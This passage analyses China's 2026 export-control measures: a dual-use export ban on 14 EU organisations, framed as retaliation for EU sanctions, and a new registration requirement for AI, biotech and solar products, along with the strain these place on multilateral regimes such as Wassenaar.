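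On 24 July 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to 14 organisations in the EU. They include the German arms maker Rheinmetall, the Italian motor manufacturer Lafert and the French semiconductor laboratory III-V Lab, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). The ban also prohibits people and companies outside China from passing on dual-use items of Chinese origin to these organisations, and requires any deals under way to stop at once. A Dutch dealer with Chinese magnets in stock could therefore break Chinese law by selling them to Lafert.

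The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, but its spokesperson also called the ban a response to the EU's latest sanctions against Russia, which had named 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. The matching number suggests that retaliation explains the timing better than any new concern about magnets. A European measure against diversion to Russia therefore led directly to European companies losing supplies, a loss that studies of lost export sales don't count.

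China extended a milder requirement in October 2026. It will add 40 products in AI, biotechnology and solar power to a list of goods that exporters must register before shipping, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. Registering a product does not place it on the dual-use list and need not stop any sale. The most obvious use of registration is that Beijing can learn which foreign companies depend on which Chinese products, and this can help it choose what to restrict next.

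Other governments are starting to plan for this. SIPRI (2026) reports that Australian officials, academics and companies met in Canberra in September 2026 to discuss how Chinese controls could disrupt the supply of parts and materials for Australia's armed forces, and what happens to the multilateral regimes when large powers use export controls to compete. The Wassenaar states have long told countries outside the Arrangement that their list exists to prevent dangerous arms build-ups, not to hold back anyone's economy. That is harder to argue when the United States justifies chip rules by citing its lead in AI and China responds to sanctions with an equal number of bans.
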